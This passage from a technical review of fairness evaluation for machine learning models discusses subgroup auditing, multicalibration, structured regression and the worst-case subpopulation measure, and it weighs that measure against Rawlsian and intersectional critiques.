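The final model is a mixture that picks one of the Learner's classifiers at random for each case. If both players have perfect learning algorithms, the process eventually converges to the most accurate mixture that meets the limit. Kearns and colleagues also give a slower version that provably gets close to that mixture in a reasonable number of rounds.

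Kearns and colleagues tried the game on data about 1,994 American communities, to predict which were in the top 30% for violent crime. The Auditor could define groups by weighted scores of 18 attributes, mostly about race, such as the racial makeup of the residents and of the police force. The resulting models ranged from one with a 21% error rate and no violation that the Auditor could find to one with a 12% error rate and a worst score of 0.025. A score of 0.025 could mean a 10-point gap for a group with a 25% share or a 50-point gap for one with a 5% share. Always predicting low crime would have been wrong 30% of the time. They measured these results on the same data they used for training, so both the errors and the gaps could be larger in new communities.

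Kearns and colleagues also describe a related requirement for models that output a probability. Hébert-Johnson and others developed it independently and called it multicalibration. A model is calibrated if, for example, about 30% of the people it gives a 30% risk have the outcome. That can hold overall even if half of those people have a true risk of 10% and the other half 50%. Multicalibration requires predictions to be approximately calibrated within every group in a rich class, so it would not allow this error if a rule in the class separated the two halves. The training method again uses an agnostic learner to find groups where the predictions are off. Multicalibration does not guarantee equal accuracy, since outcomes may be harder to predict in one group than in another.

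### The objection about small groups

Himmelreich and colleagues object to multiplying a gap by the size of the group. Under this rule, a group ten times smaller than another can have a gap ten times larger before the model fails the test. If γ is 0.01, a group with less than 1% of the people has no protection, because even a gap of 100 points would score below the limit. In the example of 1,024 equal groups, no full combination of the five attributes could make the model fail. They argue that a fairness standard should not be lower for disadvantaged groups than for others, and small groups are often disadvantaged.

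They also argue that the rule discourages people from collecting data. Suppose a model is right 85% of the time overall but only 15% of the time for one group. If the group makes up 1% of the data, its score is the accuracy gap times that share, 0.7 × 0.01, or 0.007. If the evaluator collects more data on the group until it makes up 20%, and both accuracy figures stay the same, the score rises to 0.7 × 0.2, or 0.14 (the paper misprints this as 0.014). With a limit of 0.05, the model would pass before the extra data was collected and fail afterward.

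Himmelreich and colleagues looked for this effect by training models on increasing shares of a small group's data. In two of the four datasets they present, the score rose for every small group. In the other two, the pattern was less regular, but the score rose at least initially for nearly every small group. When they enlarged the whole dataset evenly, the scores stayed about the same or fell.

Kearns and colleagues defended the weighting as a statistical necessity, since nobody can estimate a rate reliably from a handful of people. This justifies setting aside groups that are too small to measure, but not discounting gaps that can be measured well. In a dataset of a million people, a group with a 0.5% share has 5,000 members. An error rate of 15% in that group would have a standard error of only half a percentage point, but with γ at 0.01 the group would still have no protection.

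The argument about data collection is weaker. The definition refers to a group's share of the population, so an auditor who oversamples a group can correct for this by using its true population share. Auditors who don't know that share, or who take it from data that underrepresents the group, would still face the problem.

As an alternative, Himmelreich and colleagues suggest requiring the same minimum accuracy for every group and taking account of the uncertainty in each measurement. For a group of n people with measured accuracy m, they calculate

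m ± 1.64 × √(m(1 − m)/n)

When a group is very small, whether the model passes depends mainly on who has the burden of proof. An optimist presumes that the model is good enough unless the data show otherwise, and so uses the upper estimate of its accuracy, while a pessimist demands proof and uses the lower one. With ten people and a measured accuracy of 85%, the pessimist could certify only about 66%, while the optimist could not rule out 100%.

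The pessimist's approach rewards collecting data, but a few people can determine its result. On a dataset of German borrowers, Himmelreich and colleagues got a pessimistic score of 0.12 because of one two-person group. They also don't resolve how to adjust for testing many overlapping groups at once.

### Borrowing information from related groups

Herlihy and colleagues keep all the small groups and try to estimate their results more accurately. The usual method uses only the six Hispanic women over 80 to estimate how well the model serves Hispanic women over 80. Herlihy and colleagues also use what the data show about other Hispanic patients, other women and other people over 80. Their method, structured regression, works in three steps:

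1. Calculate the raw result for each group, such as its error rate.
2. Fit a formula that predicts these results from a common baseline, an adjustment for each attribute value (such as "Hispanic" or "over 80"), and a further adjustment for each full combination. The formula can also include other facts about the group, such as its average number of earlier hospital visits. Larger groups count for more in the fit, because their raw results are more reliable.
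3. Add a penalty for large adjustments, so that the formula departs from the baseline only where the data justify it.

The formula reproduces the raw results if there is no penalty, and gives every group the same estimate if the penalty is very large. Herlihy and colleagues choose a penalty in between by cross-validation, which checks how well formulas fitted to part of the data predict the rest.

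One test of structured regression used a model that predicts which diabetes patients will return to hospital within 30 days. The researchers treated 73,988 hospital admissions as the whole population, so that they knew the true result for each of the 32 groups, and repeatedly drew test sets of 5,000. Structured regression's estimates were substantially closer to the true results than the raw results were, with the largest improvement in groups of 25 people or fewer.

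Two much older techniques, the James–Stein estimator and empirical Bayes, did about as well as structured regression. Both simply pull each group's result toward the overall average, so most of the gain seems to come from moderating extreme results rather than from the details of the formula. Herlihy and colleagues prefer structured regression partly because it has established ways to calculate confidence intervals.

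Those intervals were up to 20% narrower than the usual ones and still contained the true value about as often as they should. Getting a 20% reduction by collecting more data would take about 56% more of it. For a group of ten people with an error rate of 15%, though, the same reduction would only lower the standard error from 11 percentage points to about 9. For some measures, the groups were still too small to support any conclusion. Herlihy and colleagues found no significant differences in the share of returning patients that the model missed, but they warn that the intervals were too wide for this to be evidence of equal performance.

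Borrowing information can also hide the groups an evaluator is looking for. If a model serves a small group far worse than one would predict from its separate attributes, the method will pull that group's estimate toward those of related groups. In the earlier example of document summaries, with few cases per combination, structured regression would estimate a rate close to the 15% average for all eight combinations, although each one's true rate was either 5% or 25%. With enough data, the adjustments for full combinations would recover the true rates, but the raw results would then be reliable too.

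Herlihy and colleagues also reanalyzed a study of five commercial speech recognition systems, from Google, IBM, Amazon, Microsoft and Apple. The systems made the most mistakes on Black men, followed by Black women, white men and white women. An analysis that treated the study's 4,282 audio clips as independent found a significant interaction between race and gender. But the clips came from only 105 people, and one person's clips tend to have similar error rates. When Herlihy and colleagues first averaged each speaker's results, separate effects of race and gender explained the differences, and the evidence for an interaction disappeared. An interaction might still exist, but 105 speakers were too few to show it.

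## Measuring the worst subpopulation of a given size

Every method described so far needs either a list of groups or a fixed type of rule for defining them. The measure that Li and colleagues first presented in 2021 needs neither. It gives the highest average loss in any part of the data larger than a set minimum size, whether or not anyone could describe the people in it.

### The definition

The evaluator chooses the core attributes, Z, and a minimum size, α, such as 20% of the data. Let P be the distribution of Z in the data. A distribution Q counts as a large enough subpopulation if mixing it with some remainder, Q′, gives back the full data:

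P = aQ + (1 − a)Q′, with a ≥ α

The number a is the subpopulation's share of the data. A subpopulation can include everyone with certain attributes, nobody with them, or a random fraction of them. The worst-case subpopulation performance, W_α, is the highest average conditional risk in any subpopulation that meets this condition:

W_α = max E_Q[μ(Z)], over all Q with a share of at least α

Despite the word "performance", W_α is a loss, so higher is worse.

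The formula uses μ(Z), the expected loss for people with core attributes Z, instead of the loss on each case. If a model is wrong on 15% of cases, the worst 15% by actual loss are its mistakes, with an error rate of 100%. This would be true of any model with the same overall error rate, even if its mistakes were spread evenly across groups. Averaging first over people with the same core attributes removes the chance variation between individual cases, so W_α rises above the overall average only if the errors are related to Z.

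### Why no list is needed

There are infinitely many subpopulations, but finding the worst one takes only three steps:

1. No kind of case can be more than 1/α times as common in the subpopulation as in the full data. If α is 20%, people who make up 3% of the data can make up at most 15% of the subpopulation.
2. To get the highest average, include all the cases with the highest conditional risk, then those with the next highest, and so on. If a subpopulation left out a high-risk case and included a lower-risk one, swapping them would raise its average.
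3. Stop when the subpopulation reaches a share of α. Any further cases would have a conditional risk no higher than those already included, so they could not raise the average.

W_α is therefore the average conditional risk of the α share of cases where that risk is highest. This tail average is called the conditional value-at-risk (CVaR). Monteiro Paes and colleagues apply it to the gaps of listed groups, while Li and colleagues apply it directly to the conditional risk.

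The worst 30% of faces for Microsoft's product in *Gender Shades* is the mixed set described earlier, which contains all the darker-skinned women and about a third of the darker-skinned men.

The steps also work for continuous attributes. In the earlier example, the model did worst on people aged 55 to 64, who made up a quarter of the data. W_α at 25% is 30%, and the evaluator can calculate it without choosing an age band. However, the evaluator needs a good estimate of how the error rate varies with age, which is harder to get than a group average.

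### The dual formula

To calculate W_α, Li and colleagues use an equivalent formula from the literature on investment risk:

W_α = min over η of { η + E[(μ(Z) − η)₊] / α }

The plus sign sets negative values to zero, so (μ(Z) − η)₊ is the amount by which a case's conditional risk exceeds a threshold, η.

For any threshold η, the expression in braces is an upper limit on the average risk in every allowed subpopulation. Each case's risk is the sum of the part up to η and any excess above it. The part up to η averages at most η. The excess averages E[(μ(Z) − η)₊] over the full data, and it averages at most 1/α times that in the subpopulation, because no kind of case can be more than 1/α times as common there as in the full data.

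The limit becomes exact when η is the (1 − α)-quantile of the conditional risk. If α is 20%, this threshold separates the highest-risk 20% of cases, which form the worst subpopulation, from the other 80%. The formula replaces a search over infinitely many distributions with a search for one number, η.

### A worked example

In the earlier example of document summaries, four of the eight equal cells had an error rate of 25% and four had 5%. If Z consists of race, income and document length, the worst subpopulation contains only high-error cells until α reaches 50%. After that it has to include some low-error cases, and

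W_α = (0.5 × 25% + (α − 0.5) × 5%) / α = 5% + 10%/α

| Minimum size (α) | Worst subpopulation | W_α |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 50% | High-error cases only | 25% |
| 66.7% | All high-error cases and a third of the low-error ones | 20% |
| 80% | All high-error cases and three fifths of the low-error ones | 17.5% |
| 100% | Everyone | 15% |

The dual formula gives the same results. For α = 80%, the threshold is 5%. Half of the cases exceed it by 20 points, so the average excess over all cases is 10 points. Dividing by 0.8 gives 12.5 points, and adding the threshold gives 17.5%.

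When many cases tie at the threshold, the average should include only enough of them to reach the minimum size. Here, any three fifths of the low-error cases can be used, so several different subpopulations are equally bad. Averaging all cases at or above the threshold would instead give 15%, because every case has a risk of at least 5% and would be included.

### Reading the certificate

An evaluator who cannot settle on a minimum size can instead set an acceptable loss and find the smallest α at which W_α does not exceed it. This value is the robustness certificate, α*. With an acceptable error rate of 20%, the formula above gives 5% + 10%/α = 20%, so α* is two thirds. Every subpopulation with at least two thirds of the data has an error rate of 20% or less, but for any smaller minimum size, at least one subpopulation exceeds 20%.

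A smaller α* is better, since the guarantee then covers smaller subpopulations. An α* of two thirds is a poor result because the model fails the evaluator's standard on a subpopulation that contains most of the data. If the acceptable rate were 25%, α* would be zero, because no cell has a higher rate. If the acceptable rate were 10%, there would be no certificate, because the overall average is already too high.

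*Gender Shades* provides a real comparison if we treat its measured error rates for the four groups as exact. Suppose that a 15% error rate is acceptable. Microsoft's and IBM's products both pass on average, but α* is about 35% for Microsoft and 81% for IBM. To bring IBM's error rate down to 15%, the evaluator has to include all darker-skinned people, all lighter-skinned women, and more than a third of lighter-skinned men.

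The certificate guarantees only an average. In the document example, subpopulations that meet the 20% limit still contain many cases with an error rate of 25%. α* also doesn't show how high the error rate gets in smaller subpopulations. Another model could have an error rate of 55% on a fifth of the cases and 5% on the rest. It would have the same overall error rate as the first model, 15%, and the same α*, two thirds, but would make more than twice as many mistakes on the worst fifth of cases. An evaluator should therefore look at W_α for a range of sizes as well as at α*.

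### Combining several sizes

Li and colleagues also allow an evaluator to average W_α over several sizes, with more weight on the sizes that matter most. Giving equal weight to the worst 20% and to everyone yields 20% for the first model above and 35% for the second. An evaluator who is unsure about the weights can take the highest result over a set of possible weightings. All measures built this way are coherent risk measures, a class that finance researchers defined by four rules. If one model's losses are at least as high as another's everywhere, its risk must be at least as high. Adding a fixed amount to every loss must add the same amount to the risk, and multiplying every loss by ten must multiply the risk by ten. The risk of a weighted average of two models' losses must not exceed the same weighted average of their risks. Conversely, under mild technical conditions, any coherent measure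 that depends only on how common each level of loss is can be written as the highest result over a set of weightings of W_α, so choosing such a measure means choosing how much to care about subpopulations of different sizes.

### The appeal to Rawls

Li and colleagues write that their approach "instantiates Rawls' theory of distributive justice". In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the American philosopher John Rawls asked what principles people would choose for their society if they did not know their own place in it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position*, Rawls's principles first secure basic liberties and fair equality of opportunity. The difference principle then requires economic inequalities to leave the least advantaged better off than they would be under any alternative system. Li and colleagues treat a model's loss as what is distributed and the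 worst subpopulation as the least advantaged.

On this reading, α determines how much the evaluator cares about the worst-off relative to everyone else. When α is 100%, W_α is the ordinary average, which a utilitarian would minimize if loss measured harm. As α shrinks, W_α approaches the highest conditional risk of all. Rigobon (2023), in *From Utilitarian to Rawlsian Designs for Algorithmic Fairness*, constructs a similar scale from individual losses, using

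(1/λ) × log(average of e^(λ × loss))

This is close to the average loss when λ is small and close to the single worst loss when λ is large. Rigobon concedes that this greatly simplifies Rawls, since it takes the basic liberties and equal opportunity for granted.

In one respect, the worst α share matches Rawls better than the single worst-off person does, because W_α is an average over a group. According to *Who are the least advantaged?* (2006), Rawls was concerned with the total or average benefits of a larger group than the very worst-off, although people usually read his difference principle as giving them priority.

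Economists have also developed a less strict version of Rawls's rule that includes W_α as a special case. Mongin and Pivato (2021), in *Rawls's difference principle and maximin rule of allocation*, judge a distribution by its lowest weighted average over a set of weightings of people. This is the ordinary average if only equal weights are allowed, and Rawls's rule in its strictest form if all the weight can go to one person. W_α lies between these extremes because it caps each person's weight at 1/α times an equal share.

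Mongin and Pivato also note that chance can enter Rawls's rule in two ways. Society can work out each person's expected income and take the lowest, or find the lowest income in each possible outcome and average those. The two methods can rank policies differently. W_α uses the first, since it averages over people with the same core attributes before looking for the worst-off. Suppose the average squared error in a drug dose is 4 for patients of a certain age and sex. Every dose might be off by 2 milligrams, or one dose in a hundred might be off by 20 and the rest exactly right. W_α is the same in both cases, although the second could be far more dangerous. Mongin and Pivato recommend combining the two methods. The second method would be of little use for yes-or-no errors, though, because any imperfect model used on enough people will almost certainly be wrong about somebody.

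### Why a low W_α is not Rawlsian justice

According to a Prindle Institute commentary (2026), Rawls's idea of fairness applies to the basic structure of society, such as its constitution, courts, property law and economy. His least advantaged are the people with the poorest prospects in life, and a given model may serve them well. For example, a drug-dosing model might make its largest errors on wealthy patients with a rare gene.

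*Navigating Fairness Measures and Trade-Offs* (2023) avoids this confusion in its defense of using the difference principle for algorithms. It judges models by how well off they would leave the worst-off members of society, including people of low socioeconomic status. On that view, a less accurate model that treats the worst-off better can be the right choice, unless its extra mistakes end up hurting them. W_α does not measure such effects, because it ranks people only by how wrong the model is about them.

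W_α for a single model also cannot establish that the model satisfies the difference principle. Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2024), in *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?*, point out that applying a rule of doing the best one can for the worst-off always requires comparing feasible alternatives. A W_α of 25% would satisfy such a rule if no available model did better, and one of 10% would violate it if another model could achieve 5%. The certificate is closer to sufficientarianism, which requires everyone to have enough of some good. Himmelreich and colleagues favor that theory as a basis for fairness tests, but the evaluator must still justify what counts as enough.

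*If the Difference Principle Won't Make a Real Difference in Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) argues that applying the principle locally, with each developer doing the best possible for the worst-off, does not ensure fairness across society. Suppose that a bank and an employer each choose between two models. One is wrong about 10% of people in each of two equally large groups. The other is wrong about 2% of one group and 12% of the other. If both choose the model with the lower W_α, with α at 50%, they take the even model and together make 20 mistakes per hundred people in each group. If the bank's uneven model favors one group and the employer's favors the other, the two uneven models would together make only 14 mistakes per hundred people in each group.

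These objections defeat the claim that W_α puts Rawls's theory into practice, but the case for using the measure doesn't depend on that claim. A hospital has good reason to want a dosing model that works for all of its patients, whatever justice requires of society as a whole.

### A worst case that is no social group

In the document example, the worst half of the cases contains equal numbers from each of the four combinations of race and income, so a critic could fairly say that W_α has revealed a technical fault rather than a disadvantage to any social group.

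In *Gender Shades*, by contrast, the worst fifth of faces for Microsoft's product consists entirely of darker-skinned women. W_α alone does not distinguish these situations, because it depends only on how common each level of risk is. If two equally large groups swapped error rates, W_α would stay the same, even if one group had a long history of discrimination and the other had none.

Hertweck and colleagues recommend checking first how far a system departs from the ideal distribution among individuals, and then whether those departures fall more heavily on some social groups. An evaluator could use W_α for a version of the first check, then compare the membership of the worst subpopulation with that of the full data. If Black women make up 6% of the data and 25% of the worst subpopulation, the finding is a social concern as well as a technical one. If their share is 6% in both, the evaluator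 should look for a cause in the task. The first check is still worth doing on its own, because a comparison of social groups would miss a group that nobody thought to name.

### Intersectionality and power

Other critics object to treating intersectionality as a matter of error rates at all. Kong (2022), in *Are “Intersectionally Fair” AI Algorithms Really Fair to Women of Color?*, argues that intersectionality is mainly about how racism, sexism and other forms of oppression combine, and only secondarily about combinations of attributes. Face datasets contain few Black women partly because of who collects the pictures, who works at technology companies and whose faces people think of as typical, and dividing the test results more finely does not reveal these causes.

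Ovalle, Subramonian and colleagues (2023), in *Factoring the Matrix of Domination*, found the same narrowness across the field. They reviewed 30 papers on AI fairness and intersectionality, checking each against six themes from the social-science literature. Nearly all (97%) dealt with complexity, which usually meant crossing several attributes. Only 53% dealt with power, even though a paper counted if it addressed just one of the reviewers' questions about it.

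Kong mainly criticizes the demand for equal outcomes across all subgroups, arguing that anyone who makes it must either keep dividing groups until only individuals are left or stop at an arbitrary point. In Kong's view, leaving out groups because they are statistically small is just another form of fairness gerrymandering.

Li and colleagues avoid part of this dilemma, since they neither divide people into groups nor require equal results. But their minimum size is still a cut-off. Suppose a model is always wrong about 1% of people and never wrong about anyone else. With α at 5%, the worst subpopulation consists of that 1% and another 4% for whom the model makes no errors, so W_α is only 20% and the model would pass a limit of 20%.

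Himmelreich and colleagues' objection to lower standards for small groups therefore applies here too, though less strongly than to the score that Kearns and colleagues use. Under W_α, the same limit applies to a group with 5% of the data and one with 50%, and only groups below the minimum size get weaker protection. Plotting W_α for many minimum sizes shows the effect of the cut-off, but someone still has to choose a cut-off where there is too little data to estimate W_α for smaller groups.

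Kong also describes how airport body scanners treat nonbinary travelers. The security officer has to press a button for "male" or "female", and the scanner may then flag a body that doesn't match the chosen type. Because the system has no third category, nobody can calculate a false alarm rate for nonbinary people from its records. Li and colleagues' measure might still detect the problem if Z included the body measurements themselves, since it doesn't need named categories. If Z included only the button pressed, these travelers' false alarms would be averaged into the rates for men and women.

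Li and colleagues accept much of the criticism about power. They call their method "no panacea" and acknowledge that it does not account for the difference in power between those who deploy a system and those subject to it. The critics do not want evaluators to stop measuring. Ovalle and colleagues say that they do not reject subgroup fairness outright, and Kong calls equalizing results across subgroups a step forward. Measurement can also lead to change, as when companies improved their face classifiers after *Gender Shades*. But *Gender Shades* did not address why the companies had not already tested their own products on Black women.

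### What W_α can show about discrimination

If Z includes race, gender and age, and W_α is 10% at a minimum size of 5%, then no combination of those attributes that covers at least 5% of the data has an error rate above 10%. Provided the estimate of W_α is accurate, this holds for every age band and for combinations that nobody thought to test.

A low W_α does not show that the model treats groups equally. The error rate could be 10% for Black women and 1% for white men, and a court or regulator might object to that gap even if the evaluator finds both rates acceptable. A high W_α does not prove discrimination either, because the worst subpopulation might consist of blurred photographs of all kinds of people, or of patients whose illness is hard for anyone to diagnose. To argue that the model discriminates, an evaluator would have to find out who is in the worst subpopulation and why the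 model fails them.

Like any measure based on loss, W_α also takes the recorded outcomes as correct. Kong describes a philosophy graduate program to which 30 white men and 3 Black women apply. Admitting a third of each group would mean admitting ten white men and one Black woman. Kong argues that fairness might require admitting two or all three of the women, given the obstacles they have faced in a field where few Black women have ever earned doctorates. If the program trained a model to predict its own past decisions, W_α would measure only how well the model reproduced them.

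## Choosing the attributes, the loss and the minimum size

Someone has to choose the core attributes, the loss and the minimum size for the worst-case measure, even though the evaluator doesn't have to list groups. A poor choice can hide a badly served group or make a sound model look bad.

### Which attributes to include

A search can only find a disadvantage that is linked to something in Z. Suppose a hospital's model has an error rate of 40% for patients who need an interpreter and 10% for everyone else. One patient in ten needs an interpreter, but the records don't show which ones. If that need is unrelated to the recorded attributes, every combination of them has an error rate of 13%, and so does the worst subpopulation the search can find, whatever its size.

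The search does better when a recorded attribute is correlated with the missing one. Suppose 20% of the patients were born abroad, and half of them need an interpreter while nobody else does. Patients born abroad then have an error rate of 25%. If Z includes country of birth, W_α at 20% is also 25%, which reveals the problem but understates the error rate for patients who need an interpreter. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025) describes the most favorable situation, in which groups differ so much that their recorded attributes predict group membership almost perfectly. Leaving the group out of Z then does little harm.

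Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong (2020), in *Distributionally Robust Losses for Latent Covariate Mixtures*, assume that knowing the unrecorded attribute would change nobody's conditional risk by more than some amount, δ. Including the attribute could then raise W_α by at most δ. For example, if W_α is 20% and δ is 5 points, the true worst case is at most 25%. The evaluator cannot determine δ from the data, and has to guess it or take it from other studies.

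No choice of Z helps people who are missing from the test data. Subbaswamy, Sahiner and colleagues (2024) present AFISP in *A data-driven framework for identifying patient subgroups*. AFISP finds the subset of the data on which a model performs worst, then looks for short descriptions of the patients in it. They warn that it would miss poor performance on patients with HIV if the data included few or none of them. Their main test used 91 attributes of 60,998 hospital stays, including age, sex, the circumstances of admission and more than 80 illnesses. The attributes did not include race, so the search could have detected a racial disparity only through attributes correlated with race.

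Adding an attribute can never lower W_α, because every subpopulation that was possible without it is still possible with it. In the earlier example of document summaries, adding document length to race and income raises W_α from 15% to 25% for minimum sizes up to 50%. Li and colleagues took the cautious approach with warfarin and put all of the model's inputs in Z, including genetic markers and other illnesses, because they wanted a guarantee for every kind of patient.

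But W_α depends on the expected loss for people with the same attributes, and with dozens of attributes hardly any two patients match. The evaluator therefore has to estimate that loss with another model, which may smooth over a small region where the loss is high. A wide Z also makes results harder to compare. If one developer reports a W_α based on three attributes and another reports one based on ninety, the second figure may be higher even if the second model is better.

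### Holding some attributes fixed

Sometimes the evaluator wants to know what would happen if one thing changed and the patients stayed the same, for example because a hospital may plan to order more blood tests. If Z includes both age and test orders, the worst subpopulation may just be older, and the evaluator would learn little about the effect of testing.

In *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift*, Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria (2020) let the evaluator name attributes whose distribution must be the same in the worst-case subset as in the full data. Their method takes the same share of cases from every combination of these fixed attributes, and uses the attributes that may vary to choose the worst cases within each combination. They tested a model that diagnoses sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, on 10,000 emergency patients, fixing demographics and disease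 status but letting the pattern of test orders vary.

The hospital had ordered the test for 11% of these patients, but for 23% of those in the worst 39% of cases. The rate was also 23% at a second hospital with similar patients, where the model's actual accuracy roughly equaled its estimated accuracy on that worst 39%. This is a single comparison within one hospital network, but the researchers had used the second hospital's data only to decide which subpopulation size to compare.

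### Why the outcome usually stays out of Z

Z should normally exclude the outcome the model has to predict. If Z contains both the model's inputs and the true outcome, these determine the loss, so each case's conditional risk equals its observed loss. The result is called the joint worst case, because a subpopulation can then depend on both inputs and outcomes. If Z contains only inputs, the result is called the marginal worst case.

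If a model errs on a random 10% of cases, the joint worst-case error rate at α = 10% is 100%, because the worst tenth by observed loss consists entirely of the model's mistakes. The marginal worst-case error rate is only 10%.

For yes-or-no errors, the joint worst case contains no information beyond the average. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021), in *Boosted CVaR Classification*, show that for any model that always gives the same answer to the same input, it equals

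min(1, average error / α)

At a minimum size of 20%, a model with a 6% error rate has a joint worst case of 30%, and a model with an 8% error rate has one of 40%, regardless of which people the errors affect. *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* (2016) had already proved a related result for training, that minimizing a joint worst case with this loss is essentially the same as minimizing the average error.

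### A noisy majority

When the model predicts a quantity, the joint worst case can also identify the wrong people. Duchi and colleagues show this with artificial data with one input, X, and one outcome, Y. For 85% of people, X lies between 0 and 1, and Y equals X plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1. For the other 15%, X lies between −1 and 0, and Y is exactly −X. The model must be a straight line through zero, and the loss is the absolute difference between its prediction and Y. No such line fits both groups, because the best slope is 1 for the majority and −1 for the minority.

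Consider two possible lines, one with a slope of 1 and a flatter one with a slope of 0.5:

| | Slope 1 | Slope 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss, majority | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Average loss, minority | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Joint worst case, α = 15% | 1.89 | 1.89 |
| Marginal worst case, α = 15% | 1.16 | 1.01 |

With a slope of 1, about three quarters of the people in the joint worst case come from the majority. Their outcomes fell far from the line by chance, and no model could have predicted which people this would happen to. In the marginal worst case, about 60% of the people come from the minority. The rest come from the majority because the line is nearly right for minority members whose X is close to zero.

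Halving the slope cuts the minority's average loss by a quarter and barely raises the majority's, so the marginal worst case falls. But the joint worst case stays the same because it mostly reflects noise.

Noise can distort even the marginal worst case when some groups are harder to predict than others. If the noise in this example were twice as large, the majority's average loss with a slope of 1 would be 1.60, and about 80% of the marginal worst case would also come from the majority. *Efficient Stochastic Approximation of Minimax Excess Risk Optimization* (2023) notes that one very noisy distribution can dominate the maximum, so that the others are "essentially overlooked".

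Agarwal and Zhang (2022), in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*, propose subtracting the lowest loss that any available model could achieve on each distribution, which leaves only the avoidable loss. They concede that the ordinary worst case is arguably the better guide in some situations. Patients whose illness is hard to predict, for example, suffer the consequences of unavoidable mistakes too.

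An evaluator seldom knows the lowest achievable loss, but can compare the model with an existing method on the same people. Subbaswamy and colleagues also measured the accuracy of qSOFA, a simple warning score already in use, on the sepsis model's worst subpopulations. The model was more accurate than qSOFA at every subpopulation size.

### When to include the outcome

Including the outcome makes sense when Z has few other attributes and one kind of error matters most. In the sepsis data, 2.1% of patients had the disease, so a model that never diagnosed it would be wrong on only 2.1% of patients. If Z contains sex and disease status, W_α at 2.1% is 100%, which is a useful warning that the model misses every patient with sepsis.

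Including the true outcome among the attributes can also be useful when the mix of outcomes may change after the model's release. Li and colleagues included the true type of land use when they tested models on satellite images, because some types were much harder to recognize than others.

The outcome should stay out of Z when it is largely a matter of chance. If every patient has a 10% chance of returning to the hospital, the best yes-or-no prediction is "no" for everybody. With the outcome in Z, the worst tenth would be the patients who did return, and even this prediction would have an error rate of 100% on them. A compromise, used in the sepsis test, is to require the worst subpopulation to have the same share of ill patients as the full data.

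### How small a group to protect

Li and colleagues suggest basing the minimum size on a proxy group, a known group the evaluator wants to protect. In the warfarin data, the smallest racial group among patients aged 50 or over makes up 5% of all patients, so they would set α at 5%. The guarantee then covers the proxy group and every other subpopulation of at least that size.

The right share is the group's share of the test data, which may be far below its share of future users. Jeong and Namkoong (2020), in *Assessing External Validity Over Worst-case Subpopulations*, apply the same measure to the effects of medical treatments and social programs, and recommend a smaller α when the data are unrepresentative. They note that fewer than 5% of participants in more than 10,000 cancer trials funded by the US National Cancer Institute were non-white. If a group makes up 10% of future users but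 2% of the test data, α must be 2% or less to cover it.

An evaluator can instead start from an acceptable level of performance, as with the robustness certificate. The developers of AFISP trained a simpler model as a stand-in for an existing one and used the simpler model's overall performance as the standard. The model they were testing fell below this standard on its worst 10% of cases, so they examined those cases. The evaluator should be able to defend the standard on other grounds, because almost any result looks acceptable next to a weak comparison model.

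The amount of data also limits how small α can be. With 10,000 test cases and α at 5%, the worst subpopulation contains about 500 cases. If their error rate is 20%, the standard error of that rate is about 1.8 percentage points. At α = 0.5%, there are only 50 cases and the standard error rises to 5.7 points. These figures don't include uncertainty about which cases belong to the subpopulation.

If the measure concerns only ill patients, the number of ill patients in a group matters more than the group's total size. *Beyond Demographic Balance* (2026) tested models that predict patients' deaths on 30 groups, each a combination of ethnicity, gender and insurance. The groups had between 9 and 817 patients, but the median number of deaths was five. In a group with five deaths, missing one more death lowers the share detected by 20 percentage points. The study therefore based its main comparison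 on groups with at least 100 patients and at least five deaths.

A large minimum size has its own cost, the dilution of small groups described earlier. Suppose a model has an error rate of 60% for 1% of people and 10% for everyone else. For any minimum size of 1% or more,

W_α = 10% + 0.5%/α

| Minimum size (α) | W_α |
|---|---|
| 1% | 60% |
| 2% | 35% |
| 5% | 20% |
| 10% | 15% |
| 100% | 10.5% |

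At α = 5%, this model would get the same score as one with an error rate of 20% for 5% of people and 10% for the rest. At smaller values of α, W_α rises to 60% for this model but stays at 20% for the other.

Jeong and Namkoong therefore recommend calculating the measure for a range of minimum sizes. If the excess over the typical error rate roughly doubles each time α halves, as in the table, a group smaller than α is still being averaged with people the model serves better. The evaluator should then lower α as far as the data allow.

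### Which loss to use

For a yes-or-no question, the 0-1 error counts wrong answers and ignores how confident the model was. If the model gives probabilities, an evaluator can use the squared error, known here as the Brier score, or the cross-entropy, also called log loss. When the model gives the right answer a probability of p, these are

squared error = (1 − p)²

cross-entropy = −log(p)

The squared error can't exceed 1, but the cross-entropy grows without limit as p approaches zero.

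Which group is worst off can depend on which of these losses is used. Suppose that in group A, the model gives the right answer a probability of 60% in seven cases out of ten and 40% in the other three. In group B, it gives the right answer a probability of 99.9% in nine cases out of ten and 0.1% in the tenth.

| Loss | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| 0-1 error | 30% | 10% |
| Squared error | 0.22 | 0.10 |
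| Cross-entropy | 0.63 | 0.69 |

Group A is worse off by the first two measures and group B by the third. If staff act on whichever answer is more likely, the 0-1 error describes the harm best. If they rely on the probabilities, a confident mistake may be much more dangerous than one made with low confidence. Sudjianto and Liu (2025), in *Decomposing Global AUC into Cluster-Level Contributions for Localized Model Diagnostics*, recommend the cross-entropy because it penalizes overconfident mistakes heavily. However, a few extreme cases can dominate the result.

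When a model predicts a quantity, the scale used to measure its error also matters. Li and colleagues used the squared error in the square root of the warfarin dose. On that scale, predicting 25 milligrams for a patient who needs 36 is as bad as predicting 4 for one who needs 9. With the squared error in the dose itself, the first mistake would count almost five times as much as the second, so the worst subpopulation would probably contain more patients on high doses.

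The groups found in real data also depend on the measure of performance. *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance* (2026) used three measures to search for groups that several clinical risk models served badly, and found different groups depending on the measure. Some attributes recurred across all three, including age, sex, blood pressure and the severity of heart failure. In *Beyond Demographic Balance*, a model trained with more weight on some patients remained highly accurate but detected a much smaller share of deaths. A search based on 0-1 error would largely overlook that failure unless Z included the outcome.

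The evaluator must also decide what counts as one case. The model in the AFISP test was inspired by a system that raises alerts throughout a patient's stay, but the test scored each stay once. Subbaswamy and colleagues say a full evaluation should also look at individual alerts, since the model may raise too few for some groups and too many for others.

### Why a ranking measure won't work

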